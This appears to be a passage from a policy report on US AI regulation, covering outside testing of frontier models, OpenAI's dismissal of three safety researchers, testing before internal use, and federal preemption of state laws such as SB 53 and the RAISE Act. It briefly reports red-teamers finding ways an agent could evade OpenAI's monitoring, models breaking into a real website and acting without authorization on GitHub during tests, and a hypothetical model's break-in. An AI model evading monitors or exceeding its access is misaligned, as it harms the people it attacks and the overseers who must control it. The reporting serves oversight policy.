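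A law could deal with this without making the secrets public by giving a government reviewer the full text and requiring a published opinion on whether each redaction was justified. METR did something similar voluntarily in March, when it reviewed an unredacted Anthropic report on sabotage risk and discussed what the company had cut from the public version (METR, 2026). But for the February report that it criticized in May, METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to withhold evidence, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Under a voluntary arrangement, the company and the reviewer decide each time whether the review will cover the company's reasons for withholding information.

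Consent also affects what a company's staff feel able to tell outsiders. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in a dispute that became public in October. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* quotes the company's first statement, on 1 October, that an investigation had confirmed a breach. OpenAI later called it a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not explain what the three had disclosed.

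The researchers give a different account. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak said the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI, and the researchers say in their letter that he removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. In the letter, the researchers also warn that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

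Outsiders can't tell who is right, because the evidence is in OpenAI's files. A company has to be able to discipline people who leak secrets, and the three may have broken a reasonable rule. But OpenAI wrote the rule, investigated the breach and decided the punishment, and according to Korbak, the conversations were with the body investigating OpenAI. Even if the dismissals were fair, an OpenAI engineer who notices something odd now has a reason to tell an outside tester less.

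That affects the case for voluntary access, because its supporters expect willing engineers to share information that no law could force them to disclose. A statute could help by listing what staff may tell an approved tester and protecting them from dismissal for sharing it. The company could still punish anyone who gave the same information to a competitor.

OpenAI continued to give METR access. On 22 October METR published *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*. Two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, had three weeks of deep access for the work. They found several ways an agent could avoid the company's monitoring. They also found that when they began, OpenAI wasn't monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI has since said that it monitors all such runs for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.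 A regulator would have been pleased with that result. But OpenAI could have refused this request for access, unlike a regulator's, and a developer with worse monitoring would have had more reason to refuse.

### Testing before internal use

Tests that begin shortly before release come too late to prevent accidents during internal use, such as the summer's break-ins at Hugging Face and Medicare. OpenAI said in August that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. The company had not yet released Astra but was already running it, at least in evaluations.

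Internal use can be riskier than public use in some ways. Developers may run models without the usual safeguards, give them access to valuable code and let thousands of copies work at once. A misbehaving agent inside Larkfield could tamper with Heron's successor or with the system that monitors it, whereas a customer's agent might damage that customer's files.

SAFE would require testing before internal use begins, but a developer may produce dozens of versions of a model in a few months, more than a government tester could examine. The tester could concentrate on versions that do much better than the previous one on a short standard test, which Larkfield could run itself within hours. Because this would rely on Larkfield to report its scores honestly, somebody would need to check a sample of them.

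Earlier testing also brings forward the risk that a test itself goes wrong, as one did at OpenAI in July. Two outside testers also had accidents that month. According to CyberScoop, a faulty setup at Irregular let OpenAI's models reach the public internet, where they broke into a real website they mistook for part of the test. Britain's AI Security Institute had deliberately given models internet access for one of its tests, and they behaved in unauthorized ways on GitHub, a platform for software developers. The institute said such access had been common practice because testers want to see the most a model can do. On 1 October, it described tighter security for its tests. Any law that has testers start earlier should also set rules for how they isolate the models.

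Whether an internal model does harm also depends on what the company lets it access and who monitors it. Testers should therefore examine the developer's controls along with the model, as METR and Redwood did at OpenAI. Larkfield could arrange a review of its controls before it finished training Heron, since checking whether monitoring works doesn't require the newest model.

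## Whether federal law should override state AI safety laws

California requires large developers to publish an account of how they control their models, including models that only their own staff use, but no federal statute does. New York has passed a similar law, and according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026), both states now impose duties on governance, transparency and incident reporting. Congress could leave these laws alone, add to them or override them. Many Republicans and AI companies have wanted Congress to override them, which is called preemption, in return for accepting federal rules.

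### What SB 53 and the RAISE Act require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. A company above that revenue threshold must publish a safety plan explaining how it judges whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what it does to reduce the risk, and how it protects the model's weights from theft. The plan must also cover the company's internal use of its models. The company must follow the plan, review it every year, and publish any important change within 30 days. It must also send the state's emergency services office regular summaries of the risks it sees in its internal use of models.

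The legislature's original version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025, according to Baker Botts, after legislators agreed to rewrite it. Amendments in early 2026 removed the bar on release, cut the penalties, and brought most of the text into line with California's law.

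| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| In force | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
| Main duties fall on | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | The same |
| Safety plan | Published and followed | Published and followed |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Within 72 hours |
| Who receives them | The Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
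| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Official right to examine a model | None | None |

Neither law gives federal agencies or the states access to a model, so a developer could obey both without letting any official test one. California may pass incident reports on to the federal government, so CAISI could hear about an accident second-hand.

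California's reporting duty is also narrow. A loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other incidents count if a catastrophic risk materializes, or if a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI might not have had to report it. Larkfield would not have had to report Heron's $2 million break-in at the water company. H.R. 9925, the July version of the FRONTIER Act, lists loss of control as a reportable incident in its own right, so the federal bill would be stronger than the state law on this point.

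The penalties are small for companies of this size. New York's maximum of $3 million is 0.6 percent of $500 million in revenue. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the most demanding state bills have failed, and the ones that passed match what the industry already does. So developers probably worry more about what the states might pass next than about the current laws.

### The case for one national rule

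Trump set out the main arguments for overriding state laws in a December 2025 executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). He wrote that state-by-state regulation creates "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" that is especially hard on start-ups, and that some states in effect regulate beyond their borders. In February, two House Republicans, Gabe Evans of Colorado and Nick Langworthy of New York, asked the Commerce Department to look at their own states' laws. *Reps. Gabe Evans and Nick Langworthy send letter* (Rep. Gabe Evans, 2026) warns that conflicting state rules put American leadership at risk.

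The cost of compliance depends on how many states legislate and how much their laws differ. Suppose each state's rules cost a company $300,000 a year in legal work and staff time. Fifty different sets would cost $15 million, or nearly 4 percent of Larkfield's $400 million in revenue. Two sets would cost at most $600,000, and probably much less, because New York copied so much of California's law.

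The point about start-ups is fair for laws that apply to any business using AI to screen job applicants or loan requests, but weak for the two frontier laws. Even Larkfield, which has spent $3 billion on AI, falls below the $500 million threshold. In California it would mainly have to publish a report with each new frontier model and disclose serious incidents.

National security is a better reason for federal rules. Only the federal government holds the classified hacking benchmark, knows what foreign intelligence services are attempting, and can negotiate with other countries about their models. Fifty state testing bodies would also compete for specialists whom CAISI already struggles to hire. These are convincing reasons to make testing a federal job, but they don't justify overriding state laws that require companies to publish safety plans, since a state doesn't need secret intelligence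 to require one. SB 53 also lets companies redact their plans to protect trade secrets and national security.

State AI laws also face a democratic objection. Developers are unlikely to train a separate model for California, so its legislature can shape what people in Texas get to use. Texans can't vote those legislators out, though they do elect members of Congress, who could have written a national rule at any time.

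### The case for keeping state law

Defenders of state law begin by pointing out that it already exists. If Congress overrode SB 53 without replacing it, large developers would lose a legal duty to publish and follow a safety plan, leaving only the September accord and their own policies in its place. A replacement could also leave a gap. If a federal law overrode state laws on the day it passed but gave officials 180 days to write the rules, neither the state laws nor the federal rules would be in force for about six months.

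States can also act while Congress is stuck. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation told Roll Call that preemption would be a "generational mistake" because it turns a floor under state legislation into a federal ceiling. Federal medical privacy rules are a floor, a minimum that states may exceed, whereas a ceiling would stop states from requiring more than federal law does. That limit matters a lot for AI because Congress can't know today which dangers a state might notice first in 2028.

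State officials also enforce general laws, which may matter more than the AI statutes. California's suit against OpenAI relies on unfair competition and public nuisance rules that long predate frontier models. A preemption clause limited to laws written for AI would probably allow that suit to continue, but one covering every state rule that affects a developer might end it.

These arguments support keeping state law until a federal law that covers the same issues is working. They hold even if states get some things wrong about AI, as California did by defining an incident too narrowly.

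### Why an executive order can't displace state law

The Constitution makes itself, federal statutes and treaties supreme over state law. It does not list executive orders, which can displace state law only if the president is using a power that Congress or the Constitution has granted. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a memorandum from President George W. Bush telling state courts to carry out a judgment of the International Court of Justice could not override Texas's rules on repeat appeals.

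The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal move towards preemption since December 2025, arguing that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State* (2026). EPIC's claim is slightly too broad, since an agency can override state law when Congress has given it the authority. But no statute gives the president or any agency a general power over state AI laws. The December order largely reflects this limit by directing officials to prepare a bill for Congress and to try several indirect methods in the meantime.

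The first is litigation. The order told the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the administration's policy. The task force can argue that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal rules already preempt it, or that it is otherwise unlawful. A judge would have to accept any of these arguments. The commerce argument looks weak after *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court upheld a California rule on pig pens although most of the farmers it affected were in other states.

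SB 53 is more vulnerable to a free speech challenge. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech and misinformation. A developer could argue that requiring a safety plan likewise forces it to take a position on a disputed subject, catastrophic risk. California can answer that the plan describes the company's own product and practices, much as a safety data sheet does for a chemical. California has the better argument, because the law lets a developer state whatever risk thresholds it actually uses.

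The order also uses federal funding to discourage state AI laws. It directed the Commerce Department to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws by 11 March 2026, and to make states on the list ineligible for part of their federal broadband funding as far as the law allows. Only the Justice Department met its deadline, setting up the task force on 9 January, and Commerce had still not published its list in June, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) found that the threat of losing funds still influenced Virginia legislators to hold back on AI bills. As with the request to restrict GPT-5.6, officials got part of what they wanted without having to defend their authority in court.

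The order also directed the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a national reporting standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws, but the FCC's 90 days begin only when Commerce publishes the list. The FCC would also need authority from Congress. In 2019 the D.C. Circuit struck down its attempt to block all state net neutrality laws because it lacked that authority. The order directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain when its ban on deceptive practices preempts state laws that require changes to a model's truthful output. Such a statement tells companies the FTC's view but doesn't bind courts. It wouldn't affect SB 53, because publishing a safety plan doesn't change a model's output.

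### The suit against Colorado

The December order singled out only Colorado's law. That law, passed in 2024, required developers and users of AI in areas such as lending and hiring to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination". Elon Musk's company xAI sued the state's attorney general, Phil Weiser, on 9 April 2026. On 24 April, the Justice Department moved to join the suit, its first intervention against a state AI law, as Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reported.

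The Justice Department based its case on the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection and did not claim that federal law preempts Colorado's. Suppose a bank's model approves 60 percent of applicants from one racial group and 50 percent from another, although nobody programmed it to consider race. Colorado's law exposed the bank to liability for such a gap. The department argues that the state was pushing companies to discriminate, because they would respond by adjusting results by race. When it intervened, the department also objected that the law exempted discrimination meant to increase diversity (Justice Department, 2026). Colorado can reply that a bank could close the gap without looking at race, for example by dropping a question that doesn't predict repayment.

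The equal protection theory made it easier for the federal government to join the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, the Civil Rights Act of 1964 gives the government an unconditional right to join an equal protection case that the attorney general certifies as important. The judge let the government join the same day. But the theory is hard to use against SB 53 or the RAISE Act, because a plan for preventing catastrophes doesn't treat people differently by race or sex.

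No court has ruled on it. On 27 April a magistrate judge approved an agreement that stops Weiser from enforcing the law until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's planned request for an injunction. On 14 May Colorado repealed the law and replaced it with a much narrower one that drops the duty of reasonable care and focuses on disclosure, according to Davis Polk (2026). The National Law Review concludes that this makes many of xAI's claims moot.

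The agreement also covers the replacement law, which is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 if Attorney General Weiser finishes writing the rules by then. His office filed draft rules in August and scheduled a public hearing for 26 October, according to the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026). xAI has 28 days after final adoption to ask for an injunction, and the docket showed no such request by 16 November. If Weiser adopted the rules on 15 December, xAI would have until 12 January, so the law could take effect on 1 January even though Weiser has agreed not to enforce it.

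The federal government may never get a precedent from this case, but the Colorado law it challenged has been repealed. It is unclear how much the case contributed to the repeal, since Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, had already supported limits on state AI laws, as EPIC points out. Federal officials kept citing the law after it was repealed. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) describes a federal proposal in July that used the law as an example two months after the repeal.

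In August the Justice Department also backed xAI's challenge to Minnesota's ban on AI tools that create fake nude images (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). The judge refused an injunction on 4 September, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue, and did not discuss whether the ban is constitutional. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the company appealed the same day. Neither this case nor the Colorado case concerns a frontier safety law.

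### What each side traded in Congress

Only Congress has clear authority to override state frontier AI laws, and no attempt has succeeded so far. In 2025, a group of Republican senators tried to put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill. Forty state attorneys general opposed it, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. The proposal would have frozen state legislation without adding federal safety rules, so even senators who disliked the patchwork of state laws had little reason to defend it.

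For three years, the June 2026 draft bill from Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, while leaving laws on use and deployment in place. Trahan's office said that the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", but Roll Call found that the bill did not distinguish this from preemption.

Much of what the draft offered in return came from California, including the $500 million revenue threshold and the 15-day and 24-hour reporting deadlines. The main additions were outside verification twice a year and fines of up to $1 million for each day of a violation. State attorneys general would have kept the power to enforce the new federal standards. Trahan gained a national audit requirement but gave up the states' freedom to set stricter rules on AI development for three years. To get that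 freeze, Obernolte accepted much heavier federal regulation than his party's leaders wanted.

The line between development and deployment was the draft's weakest point. A state that required any model sold to hospitals to pass a safety test would be regulating deployment. But a developer whose model failed would have to retrain it, and could argue that the state was really regulating development. Courts might have spent much of the three years deciding such cases.

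CAISI's authority under the draft would also have ended after three years, so neither side could have kept its gains without a new agreement. The design was clever, but it won over few critics. NetChoice, a technology trade group, supported the effort but objected to the "aggressive auditing regime". The Alliance for Secure AI liked the attention to catastrophic risk but opposed preemption.

| Proposal | Effect on state AI laws | What supporters of regulation would get |
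|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Frozen for ten years | No federal safety rules |
| Trahan-Obernolte draft, June 2026 | Three-year override of laws on developing models | Audits, incident reports and whistleblower protection |
| H.R. 9925, July 2026 | A narrower override | Audits and emergency orders |
| Revised FRONTIER Act, December 2026 | Stronger state laws survive | Outside verification and a power to block models |
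| SAFE Act draft and MONITOR Act | Stronger state laws survive | Testing before release |

Supporters of a federal mandate had to offer preemption of state laws in exchange. A developer gains little from federal tests added to state rules, but it may accept them if they replace those rules and prevent new ones. Republicans who distrust regulation can tell voters that they replaced fifty sets of rules with one. Democrats had little else to offer while Republicans controlled both chambers. Trump's position also favored this exchange, because the December order calls for a national law that forbids conflicting state laws, with exceptions for subjects such as child safety.

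The December bills test whether Republican support still depends on overriding state laws. When Trahan dropped the override of stronger state laws, she no longer had Obernolte's formal support, although he may have had other reasons for holding back. SAFE is a partial counterexample because Celeste Maloy, a Republican, is sponsoring it without preemption. Many Republicans in state legislatures also want to write their own AI laws, so the party is less united on preemption than the White House suggests.

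The midterms weakened Obernolte's bargaining position, although Democrats will still need Republican votes to pass a law. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects that the new Congress could bring a federal standard but won't end the patchwork of state laws. If Trump insists on preemption, Democrats will have to decide whether a law like SAFE is worth giving up the freedom to pass a stronger version of SB 53. That trade looks much better for them than it did in June, when the proposed federal duties were largely California's with audits added.

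Congress could reduce the burden of overlapping rules without overriding state laws. SB 53 already lets California's emergency services office accept compliance with a suitable federal reporting rule in place of its own, so Larkfield could satisfy both governments by sending one incident report to Washington. This would address the complaint about duplicated paperwork, but it wouldn't help developers whose main aim is to stop California from adding requirements.
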